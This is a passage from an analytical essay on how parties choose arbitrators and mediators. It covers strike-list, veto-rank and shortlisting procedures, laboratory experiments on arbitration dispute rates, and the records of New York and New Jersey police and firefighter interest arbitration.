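The rulings might not be independent, because an official with a steady bias may hurt the same party each time. A party that expects −1 from each of nine rulings expects −9 in total, so it has more reason to fight the appointment than it would for a single dispute. A short term lowers the stakes but reopens the fight at every renewal.

Having one official decide several issues over a longer term may therefore replace the dispute over the terms of an agreement with a dispute over what the official may decide, for how long, and who can renew the appointment. *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) reports that Spain's main parties could not reach the large parliamentary majority needed to renew several judicial bodies, and the appointments were delayed for years.

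### Letting an outsider appoint

The parties can let an outsider name the decision-maker if they cannot agree on one, as the 1995 Dayton peace agreement did for the Bosnian town of Brčko. A party that rejects every candidate then gets the outsider's choice instead of deadlock, so it gains much less from a veto.

If the parties can predict the outsider's choice, however, they may fight over who the outsider should be. Suppose everyone knows that the proposed appointing authority would name candidate 1. A will reject every other candidate and wait for the authority to act. B can foresee this, so B will refuse to accept that authority in the first place.

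Still, the result is now harder to predict, because B has to guess whom the authority would name and then how that person would decide. An authority that makes appointments in many unrelated disputes is also less likely to have a stake in this one. Adding an outsider therefore doesn't always shift the dispute to the choice of outsider, because the parties may eventually be unable to tell whom a choice favours.

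Commercial arbitration often mixes the two methods. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. The parties often disagree a great deal about who should preside, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Procedural Reform Two Party Appointed Arbitrators and a Presiding Expert* (2019). The post recommends appointing a subject expert later in the case, when it is clearer what expertise the dispute needs. That might calm a technical dispute, but by then the parties also know more about which kind of expert would favour them, so they have more to fight about. Another post on the blog argues that the only reliable solution is for the parties jointly, or a neutral body, to choose every arbitrator.

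When there are three or more parties, each may not be able to choose its own nominee. If two have to share a nominee while the third has its own, the two can complain of unequal treatment. *Ensuring Party Equality in the Process of Designating Arbitrators in Multiparty Arbitration* (Ugarte and Bevilacqua, 2010) credits the 1992 French court decision known as *Dutco* with prompting leading arbitration institutions to revise their rules for such cases.

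### Striking names from a list

Another method limits each party's vetoes. An agency supplies a list of, say, seven names, and two parties take turns striking one until a single name remains. Each party has only three vetoes, so one candidate is always left. If the parties rank the candidates in opposite orders, and each strikes its least preferred candidates first, the remaining candidate is the one both ranked fourth.

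The candidate left after the parties strike names from a list might still be worse than deadlock for one of them. The parties therefore have to see the list before they agree to strike from it, and they may fight over who draws it up. The method is also clumsy for large conferences. If each of 128 states could strike one name, the list would need at least 129 names.

Parties can even dispute the procedure for choosing the decision-maker. In *Roth v. Carvel Corp* (1995), an agreement gave the parties a list of five names and the right to object to them in turn until one was left. Carvel argued that it could strike two names but did not have to. A federal judge rejected that reading.

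*Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of cut-and-choose, the method by which one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. To fill one post from seven candidates, one party shortlists four and the other chooses from the list. If the candidates are numbered 1 to 7, a party that prefers low numbers will list 1 to 4, and its opponent, which prefers high numbers, will choose 4. If the opponent makes the list, it will offer 4 to 7, and the first party will again choose 4. Drawing a name at random from the seven also gives 4 on average, but two times in seven it picks 1 or 7.

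Two parties can fill several posts by having one sort the candidates into as many groups as there are posts and the other pick one person from each group. Cohen and colleagues proved that, when the parties want exactly opposite things, no other procedure selects people who better represent the whole pool. But because the selection reflects the pool, an agency that slants the pool can still slant the selection.

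### When the parties agree about some candidates

In practice, the parties' rankings of candidates are only partly opposed. As de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight point out in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, both sides may want someone competent, quick and cheap. This gives them room to agree, but it also makes it risky to strike candidates strategically.

Many agencies use a procedure called veto-rank. Each party receives the same list, strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest, without seeing the other's choices. The agency then appoints the remaining candidate with the best combined rank. Suppose a union ranks five candidates in the order Ames, Bell, Cole, Dunn, Eads, and the employer ranks them Dunn, Cole, Bell, Ames, Eads. Both know that Eads is incompetent.

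If both sides are honest, each strikes Eads and the other side's favourite. Bell and Cole then tie, and the agency draws lots. But only one side needs to strike Eads. The union can leave that to the employer, strike Cole and Dunn, and be sure of getting Bell. The employer can reason the same way and strike Ames and Bell. If both do this, only Eads is left.

De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which the two parties act simultaneously can guarantee, for all rankings and in every equilibrium, an arbitrator who meets two conditions: each party ranks the person in the middle of its list or higher, and there is no one else whom both would prefer. A shortlisting procedure, in which one party picks just over half the names and the other chooses from those, does guarantee this, provided that both think one step ahead. They also compared shortlisting with a simultaneous procedure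 in the laboratory.

However, a shortlist may give an advantage to whoever writes it. The union would list Ames, Bell and Eads, and the employer would choose Bell. The employer would list Cole, Dunn and Eads, and the union would choose Cole. Eads never gets the job, but takes a place that would otherwise go to a candidate whom the other side likes better. So the parties have a reason to argue over who writes the list.

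In *Compromising on compromise rules*, Barberà and Coelho (2022) developed a solution that lets the parties settle this as part of the procedure. In one version, one party sets the length of the shortlist, and the other decides whether to write it or choose from it. If the union sets the length at three, the employer will write the list, and if the union sets it at four, the employer will choose from it. The result is Cole in both cases. Any other length would let the employer get Dunn. If the employer sets the length instead, the result is Bell.

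Either way, the job goes to someone whom each side ranks second or third. The parties can still quarrel over who sets the length, but the choice is then between Bell and Cole rather than Ames and Dunn. This suggests that the dispute does move to the appointment, but that a good procedure can make it much smaller.

These procedures assume two parties who know each other's rankings. They also guarantee an appointment, even if one party would rather have deadlock than either Bell or Cole. Barberà and Coelho accept that parties may stall or refuse to take part if they find the rules unattractive.

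Fewer procedures are available when more than two parties are involved. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, whose work Cohen and colleagues summarise, asked which procedures guarantee every participant as much as possible. Depending on the number of participants and options, they found either a purely random choice or a mixture of limited vetoes and random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one participant who then chooses for everyone. In the three-government example, A would choose candidate 1, B would choose candidate 2, and C likes both equally. If C tosses a coin, random dictatorship gives the two candidates equal chances. On average, everyone does better than under deadlock, but the loser still wants to walk out.

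### Agreeing on a rule before anyone knows who will lose

Parties can also argue about the procedure, and about how to choose it. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, asked when such arguments stop. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. They call a rule self-stable if no other rule would get enough votes to replace it when members vote under the existing rule.

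Their model contains a strict version of Riker's argument. Suppose five members need four votes to adopt a proposal, and only three support it. The supporters would like to lower the threshold to three, but that also takes four votes, and the other two members have no reason to help. Once members know which side they are on, a vote on the rule ends in the same deadlock as a vote on the proposal.

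Before members know which changes they will favour, they judge a voting rule by how often they expect to get their way. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five members, three of whom have a one-in-two chance of favouring any given change. The fourth has a three-in-eight chance and the fifth a three-in-sixteen chance. All five would give up unanimity for a lower threshold, but they wouldn't settle on one. Under a four-vote rule, four members would vote to lower the threshold to three, and three of them would then vote to lower it to two. The two most cautious members could then raise it back to three, because two votes would be enough to change the rule.

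A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barbera and Jackson proved that majority rule is always self-stable if only a unanimous vote can change it, because any change to the threshold will have at least one opponent. But unanimity also protects other rules, including bad ones, unless everyone prefers the same replacement. If amending a rule is easier than making decisions under it, the rule may not last. In California, school bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 per cent, with 53.4 per cent voting in favour.

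The draft European constitution of 2003 would have let governments give up vetoes gradually. Where it required ministers to act unanimously, national leaders could let them decide by qualified majority instead, but only if the leaders agreed unanimously. A government could therefore give up its veto where it did not expect to lose much and keep it elsewhere.

Binding discretion, too, is easier to accept before a dispute arises, but governments may keep their vetoes even then. In Barbera and Jackson's main model, a member gains the same amount from every win and loses the same amount from every loss. But a state that fears one intolerable decision may prefer to keep its veto, no matter how often it expects to win.

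### Why a biased mediator may be more convincing

Most of these procedures favour someone in the middle. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator with no stake in the issue may be worse at persuading the parties. Kydd considers a mediator who tells one side that its opponent will fight unless it gets a concession. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to say this even if it is false, since a concession makes peace more likely, so the side that hears it learns nothing. A mediator who shares that side's interests would admit it if the opponent were bluffing, so that side can believe the mediator's advice to concede.

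Kydd compares warnings from two mediators. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine leader did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia, which Russia had supported, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish that a mediator's sympathies affect whether a warning is believed, and Kydd notes that one scholar thinks Russia no longer sided with Serbia by then and that the invasion threat was not important.

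Bias helps with only some of a mediator's tasks. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd found that a mediator trying to convince each side that the other will cooperate does best with moderate views on the issue. In a single round of talks, neither a partisan nor someone who cares only about cooperation is credible.

Other models vary in how much bias matters, partly because they define it differently. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, contrasts Kydd's result with one by Rauchhaus, who found that impartial mediators do better than biased ones. Kydd counts mediators as biased if they rank outcomes as one side does, while Rauchhaus counts them as biased only if their preferred outcome lies outside the range between the two parties' preferred outcomes. In Salamanca's model, mediators commit in advance to a known way of passing on information, and bias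 then usually makes no difference. *Biased Mediation* found that parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and that such a mediator can be as effective as a neutral one.

All these models concern mediators who can only talk. The person best placed to persuade one side may be someone the other side would never allow to decide. The parties could have a trusted ally advise each side and give a third person the power to decide.

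Kydd also mentions, in a footnote, the possibility of a mediator who agrees with one party on one issue and with its opponent on another. The parties might also accept such a person as the decider if each cares more about the issue it expects to win.

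## Experiments on arbitration, mediation and the choice of arbitrator

In theory, an arbitrator can help parties settle or discourage them, depending partly on what each side expects the award to be. Outsiders can rarely observe this in a real negotiation. In a laboratory, experimenters can give pairs of people the same sum to divide, let some of the pairs fall back on an arbitrator, and count how many fail to agree. Researchers call each failure a dispute and the share of negotiations that fail the dispute rate. With arbitration, the dispute rate measures how often people leave the decision to somebody else. A high rate doesn't mean that deadlock persists, because the arbitrator ends every dispute with an award.

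### Arbitration leads to more disputes

In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, the economist Orley Ashenfelter and three colleagues replaced the arbitrator with a computer that drew a "fair" award at random from a fixed distribution. Subjects bargained under several arbitration rules and also without an arbitrator, in which case they received nothing if they failed to agree. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, gives the experiment's dispute rates as 11.2 per cent without arbitration and 33.8 per cent with conventional arbitration.

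The subjects had no reason to exaggerate their claims to sway the arbitrator, because it was a computer that did not use their offers, and the experimenters told them so. A simpler explanation is that arbitration had left them with less to lose by disagreeing.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, tested whether people learn to settle with practice. Twenty-five pairs of students bargained without an arbitrator and another 25 with one. Each pair played 12 rounds, dividing 100 chips worth 24 cents each. Both players made an offer at the same time, saw the other's offer, and then either accepted it or held firm. If both held firm, pairs without an arbitrator got nothing. In the other pairs, a computer acted as arbitrator and gave both players the same number of chips, 45 on average and never more than 50.

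An even split was therefore at least as good as arbitration for both players, whatever their attitude to risk. With an arbitrator, the players still failed to agree in 36.7 per cent of the first six rounds and 22 per cent of the last six. Without one, they failed to agree in 18 and 6.7 per cent of those rounds.

Pairs learned to compromise from their disputes, but more slowly if they had an arbitrator. After each dispute, the gap between the players' opening offers shrank by about 9 chips without arbitration and by about 2 with it. In the simplest of Bolton and Katok's estimates, each dispute also reduced the chance of another by about 16 percentage points without arbitration and 10 with it. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was in two more elaborate estimates. Labour specialists call dependence on arbitration a narcotic effect, and usually look for it by checking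 whether disputes become more frequent as arbitration is used. Bolton and Katok instead found that disputes became less frequent, but that arbitration slowed the decline.

Even so, the pairs with an arbitrator wasted less. In a dispute, a pair lost all 100 chips without an arbitrator but only about 10 with one. The average loss per negotiation was therefore about 18 chips without arbitration and 4 with it in the first six rounds, and about 7 and 2 in the last six. This supports the claim that the power to decide resolves deadlock, and it means that a high dispute rate alone is not a reason to do without an arbitrator. The saving would probably be smaller in a dispute over several issues, because an arbitrator who doesn't know what each side values most may impose a wasteful settlement.

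### Why optimists leave the decision to an arbitrator

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* had a possible flaw in its design. Subjects under conventional arbitration saw a list of 100 past awards, while those under final-offer arbitration saw past pairs of offers and which offer had won, so the final-offer subjects may have thought the arbitrator more predictable. Dickinson (2004) corrected this in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* by giving all subjects the same kind of list.

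In Dickinson's experiment, 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 a round by exchanging numbers on a computer. Each pair played five rounds under each of four conditions: no arbitration, conventional arbitration, final-offer arbitration, and the combined rule that Brams and Merrill designed to make final offers converge.

All three kinds of arbitration led to more disputes than no arbitration. The combined rule, which in theory should have made arbitration unnecessary, led to the most disputes, and it left final offers about as far apart as final-offer arbitration did. Conventional arbitration led to the fewest disputes of the three, but the difference from final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

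Dickinson attributes these results to optimism. In related experiments, he asked 30 pairs of players what award they expected. Players who gained from a low figure expected 466 on average, while those who gained from a high figure expected 524. Optimism may do more harm under final-offer arbitration, because a party that thinks the arbitrator favors it expects to win its whole demand more often than not, whereas under conventional arbitration it expects only a somewhat better award.

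In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson later measured optimism and risk aversion separately. Subjects first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, then bargained with one partner for 15 rounds. The average subject was risk-averse but optimistic about what would happen if talks failed. Optimists were significantly more likely to end up in a dispute, while risk aversion made no significant difference. Dickinson concluded that making the outcome of a dispute more predictable would encourage settlement more than making it riskier, the opposite of Stevens's advice.

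However, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* found fewer disputes when awards varied more, which fits Stevens's view. Dickinson answers that pessimistic subjects with no aversion to risk could have produced the same data. Bolton and Katok suggest that subjects may have enjoyed small gambles but not large ones. These experiments therefore don't settle how predictable an arbitrator should be, but they suggest that a shared record of past awards won't necessarily make the parties' forecasts converge.

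### Human arbitrators reward exaggeration

Kritikos used human arbitrators because a computer that ignores the parties' offers cannot reproduce the chilling effect of an arbitrator who splits the difference. 300 students bargained in pairs, once each, over 259 units worth about €13. Another 20 students served as arbitrators and read the record of offers before deciding. Without arbitration, 4 of 50 pairs ended in a dispute, compared with 17 of 50 under conventional arbitration and 7 of 50 under final-offer arbitration.

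Under conventional arbitration, players gained by exaggerating their claims. In 12 of the 17 disputes that went to arbitration, one player opened with a high claim and the other with a moderate one. The arbitrator gave the more demanding player more than half in 11 of these, with an average award of 151 units before costs. The more demanding player had asked for arbitration in 9 of the 12. In the other five disputes, both players made high claims and the arbitrator split the sum evenly. Pairs in which both players opened with moderate claims always settled.

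Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator chose the more even of the two offers in all seven disputes. Most requests for a decision now came from the moderate player. The rule also changed the deals that players made themselves. About 80 per cent of pairs split the sum evenly, compared with fewer than half of those without arbitration. Kritikos concluded that the players adjusted their offers to the award they expected, so final-offer arbitration prevented disputes but interfered more with the bargaining.

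These results support both the theory of the chilling effect and Stevens's remedy for it. But they come from only 24 arbitrated disputes, and the arbitrators could use an even split as an obvious standard. A mediator choosing between rival treaty drafts would have no such obvious standard.

### When to exchange final offers

*An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) tested what happens when one side has private information. In the experiment, 204 students took part in 1,530 negotiations, each between a claimant and a payer. The claimant knew whether the case was strong or weak, while the payer knew only that one case in three was strong. The payer made a single offer. If the claimant refused it, a computer decided the award, and each side paid 75 cents for the arbitration.

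Under conventional arbitration, the dispute rate was 41 per cent. Under final-offer arbitration, it was 56 per cent when the players submitted their final offers after talks had failed, as in most earlier experiments, and 37 per cent when they exchanged final offers before bargaining. The 37 per cent rate is not significantly different from the rate under conventional arbitration.

When the parties bargain before arbitration, a claimant with a weak case can gain by refusing an offer, because the refusal can make the case look strong and the payer then submits a more generous final offer to the arbitrator. In theory, such a claimant should accept no less than $1.80, compared with $1 under conventional arbitration. Many payers seem to have missed this, and 35 per cent of their offers were too low to satisfy even a claimant with a weak case.

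The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves them time to settle. The poor record of final-offer arbitration in earlier experiments may therefore be partly due to when the offers were exchanged. Timing does not explain all the disputes, since under every rule claimants with weak cases refused about a quarter of the offers that should have been good enough to accept.

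The table shows dispute rates, in per cent, from the experiments that report them. In those with a no-arbitration comparison, conventional arbitration made disputes two to four times as common.

| Experiment | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* | 11.2 | 33.8 | At least as high as under comparable conventional arbitration |
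| Bolton and Katok, rounds 1–6 | 18 | 36.7 | – |
| Bolton and Katok, rounds 7–12 | 6.7 | 22 | – |
| Kritikos | 8 | 34 | 14 |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | – | 41 | 56 (final offers after talks) or 37 (before) |

### Recommending terms before imposing them

Some arbitrators try to mediate first. *Nonbinding Recommendations*, by Dickinson and Hunnicutt, gives the example of Wisconsin, where arbitrators in public-sector labour disputes impose an award only if their own mediation fails. Farber and Katz had warned against mediating first because it makes the award less uncertain. But a suggested settlement may also give the parties an obvious point to agree on.

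To find out which effect is stronger, Dickinson and Hunnicutt had a computer recommend a settlement before arbitration, drawn at random from a range of possible settlements. The players could reject it. The recommendation brought their final offers closer together and significantly reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator ignored it completely. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of the laboratory evidence, adds that disputes were rarest when the arbitrator either mostly adopted the recommendation or mostly ignored it. Disputes were more common when the arbitrator gave it intermediate weight, perhaps because the players then had less information about the likely award.

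If the same person mediates and then decides, the parties will probably read any suggestion as a forecast of the award. This resembles the treatment in which the arbitrator mostly adopted the recommendation, so combining the two jobs need not discourage settlement. However, a human mediator with the power to decide could hear confidential concessions and later use them in an award, or threaten a stubborn player with a bad award, and the computer could do neither.

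These results also do not show that a mediator without the power to decide would do as well. Dickinson and Hunnicutt compared arbitration with and without a recommendation, so the players who received one still knew that an award would follow if they failed to agree.

Mediators can also tell each side what kind of opponent it faces, which may help or hurt. Kritikos describes an experiment by Gary Charness, who first sorted players by how much of $5 they gave to someone else. Two generous players lost less to disputes when they learned that they were matched with each other, but a generous player and a selfish one lost more when both knew about the mismatch.

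The IZA World of Labor review recommends adding a stage with a non-binding recommendation rather than inventing more complicated arbitration rules. Several complicated rules have done no better than conventional arbitration in the laboratory.

### How people choose an arbitrator

de Clippel and colleagues ran their experiment on selection procedures with 158 students at New York University. The students chose among five options that stood for arbitrators. Each player's favourite was worth $1 to that player, the next 75 cents, and so on down to nothing.

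Seventy students used veto-rank, with two strikes each, and the other 88 used shortlisting, with three names on each list. Each student played 40 rounds with changing partners, ten rounds under each of four pairs of rankings.

In one pair of rankings, the players disagreed only about the top two names. For example, the union might rank the candidates Ames, Bell, Cole, Dunn, Eads, and the employer Bell, Ames, Cole, Dunn, Eads. If both are honest under veto-rank, they strike Dunn and Eads, and a lottery chooses between Ames and Bell. If the employer stays honest, the union can guarantee Ames by striking Bell and Eads instead. But if the employer also strategizes, by striking Ames and Eads, the job goes to Cole. Each side then gets 50 cents, compared with an average of 87.5 cents if both had been honest.

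Only 43 per cent of the choices in these rounds were honest. The share was 50 per cent when the players' rankings were exact opposites, and as low as 26 per cent in another set of rounds. The dishonest choices varied with the opponent's ranking, so they were not random.

The table shows how often both players preferred another candidate to the one appointed, or one player got someone from its bottom two. In theory, shortlisting should prevent both outcomes.

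| The players' rankings | Veto-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the favourite, same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| One player's favourite is the other's last choice, with some agreement on the rest | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did significantly better than veto-rank except where the players shared a second choice. In the two cases of partial disagreement where it did significantly better, it raised the players' combined earnings by only about 3 per cent. Experience improved the results of veto-rank when the rankings were exact opposites, but in the other rounds subjects who had already practised on different rankings did slightly worse.

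An earlier version of the study by de Clippel and colleagues, from 2012, tested two more procedures. In the first, players took turns striking names, which worked better than veto-rank for some rankings and worse for others. In the second, players took turns proposing a name, and any name the other player rejected was removed from the list. This second procedure did better than veto-rank but had no clear advantage over shortlisting.

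Shortlisting did less well when players shared a second choice, because some retaliated against an unfair list. Suppose the union again ranks the candidates Ames, Bell, Cole, Dunn, Eads, while the employer ranks them Cole, Bell, Ames, Dunn, Eads. Bell is the natural compromise. But if the union lists only Ames, Dunn and Eads, the employer's best choice is Ames, worth 50 cents to the employer and $1 to the union.

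Some players in the employer's position chose Dunn or Eads instead, giving up 25 or 50 cents to deny their opponent at least 75. They rarely did this when the two sides disagreed only about Ames and Bell, since there was then no compromise to leave off the list. de Clippel and colleagues think some players expected retaliation, because 42 per cent of those writing the list included Bell even though a purely selfish player would have left Bell out.

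This retaliation gives parties another reason to repeat their dispute when they choose a decision-maker. A party may reject even an acceptable candidate because it resents how the other side narrowed the choice.

### Appointments in New Jersey

Real appointments give some evidence of how opposed the parties' preferences are. De Clippel and colleagues examined 750 public-sector labour cases in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996. In each case, a union and an employer used veto-rank on a list of seven names, with three strikes each. Parties with exactly opposite preferences would not have struck any of the same names, but in 87 per cent of cases the two sides had at least one strike in common.

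Two people striking three names at random would overlap in about 89 per cent of cases, so that figure doesn't mean that the two sides agreed. Their vetoes look almost unrelated, even though the union and the employer were opposed over wages. This is evidence against the claim that parties always repeat their original dispute when they choose a decider.

However, the agency had already drawn up the list and may have left out candidates whom one side would never accept. Strategic vetoes may also hide the parties' real preferences. De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two different cases and neither had been chosen in between. The employer reversed their order about a third of the time. This may have been strategy, but the employer could also have seen little difference between the two arbitrators or thought them suited to different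 cases.

### How a treaty negotiation differs

Most of these experiments involved two people dividing a few dollars, with no lasting relationship and only one number to settle. Even the bargainers who played together for many rounds could not discuss their reasons or trade concessions on different issues. In a conference of 128 states, delegations can form coalitions, and a concession to one delegation may lose the support of another.

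The subjects could not refuse the arbitrator or ignore the award. The experiments can therefore show how people bargain once a binding decision is certain, but not whether governments would agree to one or comply with it. In the selection experiment, every procedure produced an appointment, so a player could make a bad choice out of spite but could not leave the post empty.

The consequences of failing to agree may matter even more. Subjects without an arbitrator lost everything if they failed to agree, and most of them settled. Subjects with an arbitrator had less to lose, so they had less reason to compromise. But at a conference that works by consensus, a state that wants no new rules may get what it wants from deadlock. If it had to accept an arbitrator who might impose new rules, it would have more to lose by failing to agree and more reason to negotiate. The laboratory results may therefore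 exaggerate how much an arbitrator would discourage agreement between governments. However, the same state would have good reason to refuse an arbitrator.

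## What the records of labour and interstate disputes show

Police officers and firefighters in much of the United States, like the students in the experiments, cannot refuse an arbitrator. The law forbids them to strike. If they and their city fail to agree on a contract, the law sends the dispute to interest arbitration, in which an arbitrator sets the terms. Some twenty American jurisdictions have used this procedure, several since the early 1970s, so there is a long record of how real organisations bargain when failure to agree brings a binding decision. Governments in a dispute with each other can usually refuse arbitration, so the record of interstate arbitration is much harder to interpret, because it covers only disputes that both sides chose to submit.

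### New York before and after compulsory arbitration

New York State's Taylor Law of 1967 banned strikes by public employees and offered them mediation, followed by fact-finding, in which a neutral person heard both sides and recommended terms that neither had to accept. Public employees held nearly forty strikes in the next two years. In 1974 the legislature made arbitration compulsory for police and firefighters, at first as a three-year experiment. The union and the employer each appoint one member of the arbitration panel, and the third is neutral. The panel may impose any terms it thinks right.

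The change in the law allows a comparison of the same unions and cities with and without a binding decision. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier research team's finding that, under arbitration, the probability of an impasse rose by 16 per cent but the probability of settling in mediation also rose, by 13 to 18 per cent. The parties were about 15 per cent more likely to go to arbitration than they had been to go past fact-finding to a legislative hearing. These effects are modest compared with the laboratory results, where arbitration made disputes two to four times as common. *The Public Sector Mediation Process* examined the same change and found only a marginal effect on settlement in small and medium cities and little or none in larger ones.

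Kochan and colleagues then looked at the same procedure two decades later, outside New York City.

| | Firefighters, 1974–76 | Firefighters, 1995–2007 | Police, 1974–76 | Police, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% | 74% | 40% |
| Contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% | 31% | 9% |

The later figures are partly guesswork. No agency had counted how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, so Kochan and colleagues estimated the number from 423 bargaining units and an average contract of 2.8 years. A flood had destroyed what records existed for the years between the two periods. If the true number of negotiations was half their estimate, the later award rates would double to 14 and 18 per cent, still well below those of the 1970s. The impasse rates would also double, to about their original level, so the fall in awards is a safer finding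 than the fall in impasses.

No police or firefighter unit held a full strike in those three decades, although the state recorded twelve incidents, mostly sickouts and refusals of overtime. Teachers, whom the 1974 amendment did not cover, went on strike 33 times between 1977 and 2007. Kochan and colleagues doubt that arbitration alone prevented strikes. Strikes were illegal anyway, and New York employers must keep an expired contract in force until a new one replaces it, unless the union strikes. That rule makes deadlock much easier for a union to tolerate and may have made some unions less eager for an arbitration award.

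Evidence from other states is similar. *Unionism Comes to the Public Sector* (1984), a review of the research, concluded that compulsory arbitration reduces strikes. But *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes* compared five kinds of law and found the highest strike costs where the law provided no explicit framework for bargaining or disputes. Part of arbitration's effect may come from having a procedure that everyone knows.

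### Mediators who could also decide

New York's neutral arbitrators often acted as empowered mediators. After the hearing, but before writing the award, they went back and forth between the union's and the city's appointees on the panel, seeking terms both would accept. Combining the two roles seems to have done no obvious harm in New York, though Farber and Katz had called it counterproductive. More than 40 per cent of the impasses of 1974–76 ended in an award, compared with about a quarter in the later period, and the parties settled the rest themselves.

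City representatives in the 1970s were generally satisfied with how the arbitration panels worked but still opposed the law on principle. They objected to anyone else making the decision, so a better way of choosing arbitrators would not have won them over.

The awards did not noticeably change what the officers earned. Kochan and colleagues report that raises for police and firefighters in New Jersey between 1993 and 2007 averaged 3.70 per cent a year when negotiated and 3.63 per cent when arbitrated. This is weak evidence, because a generous arbitrator raises both figures, as Farber and Katz showed. Comparing states is more informative. Between 1990 and 2000, real police pay rose by 6.5 per cent in New York, 5.9 per cent in other states with arbitration, and 8.8 per cent in states that relied on mediation and fact-finding. Kochan and colleagues found no significant effect of arbitration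 on pay after adjusting for differences between the states and their officers.

This gives some support to the claim that binding discretion is unnecessary, since wages were much the same under mediators who lacked it. But arbitration might have raised pay in one city and cut it in another without changing the average, and a union that would have lost a long stand-off cares about its own contract.

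### Whether one impasse leads to the next

Critics of arbitration feared that parties would come to depend on it, which is the narcotic effect that Bolton and Katok looked for in the laboratory. New York's early figures seemed to confirm this fear. In *Estimating the Narcotic Effect*, Kochan and Baderschneider (1981) report that the share of police and firefighter units reaching an impasse rose from 41 per cent in their first round of bargaining to 47, 59, 61 and 65 per cent in the next four.

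Most of those rounds, however, took place under fact-finding, where the recommendations were not binding, so the power to decide did not start any habit the parties were forming.

Buffalo and its police and firefighters reached an impasse every time they bargained, but this might not have been a habit. Each impasse may have made the next more likely, because relations soured or both sides learned that they could leave the hard choices to someone else. Or negotiations in Buffalo might have failed anyway. The difference matters to anyone thinking of appointing a decider, because in the first case the procedure is creating deadlocks, and in the second it is ending deadlocks that would have happened without it.

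Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalysed the New York data to test whether one impasse made another more likely for the same bargaining unit, after allowing for each unit's own tendency to get into disputes. They found that it did in the early years, but that the effect later reversed, so that units which had used the procedure became less likely to use it again.

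Butler and Ehrenberg's test relies on units that changed their behaviour. In the last three rounds they examined, 23 units reached an impasse twice and then settled, while only 7 settled first and then reached an impasse twice, which looks like parties giving up the procedure. Kochan and Baderschneider repeated the count with units that Butler and Ehrenberg had left out, some because a long contract had interrupted their bargaining, and found 11 and 10 respectively. The number of units that reached an impasse in all three rounds rose from 16 to 37. The reversal therefore depends heavily on which units the sample includes.

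Kochan and Baderschneider also objected that the test gains no information from a city like Buffalo, which never changed, although such cities worried policy makers most. They preferred to define dependence as any repeated or heavy use of the procedure, whatever the cause. That definition is sensible for a legislature budgeting for arbitrators, but Butler and Ehrenberg's is better for judging whether a decider weakens the parties' ability to settle, because a city can rely on arbitration at every round even if arbitration has not made it more quarrelsome. *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures* (Chelius and Extejt, 1985), which set out to refine the test, noted that both pairs of researchers agreed there was an effect in the early years.

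After 1995, most of New York State used arbitration less than it had in the 1970s. The exceptions were Buffalo, which still needed an arbitrator for nearly every police and firefighter contract, and Syracuse and Rochester, which also used arbitration heavily. Kochan and colleagues see a link between heavy use and financial distress. That would make sense, since a city with no money has little to offer and may prefer that an outsider take the blame for the contract.

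New Jersey's experience was similar. The state passed its arbitration law for police and firefighters in 1977, and Ashenfelter and Bloom found that the share of police negotiations going to an arbitrator fell from 49 per cent in 1978 to 34 per cent in 1979 and 30 per cent in 1980. They expected at least a quarter to keep going to arbitration. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, reports that about 9 per cent of police contract expirations led to arbitration over salaries between 1976 and 1996. The two counts may not cover the same cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Ashenfelter and Bloom's forecast was too high.

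### Arbitrators who decide alike

If every arbitrator would issue roughly the same award, the parties have little reason to fight over which arbitrator they get. New Jersey offered an unusual chance to check how similar arbitrators were, because its law required final-offer arbitration unless both sides agreed to conventional arbitration, and the same arbitrators handled both. Ashenfelter and Bloom used the conventional awards to estimate what the arbitrators thought fair, and from that predicted which final offers the arbitrators should pick.

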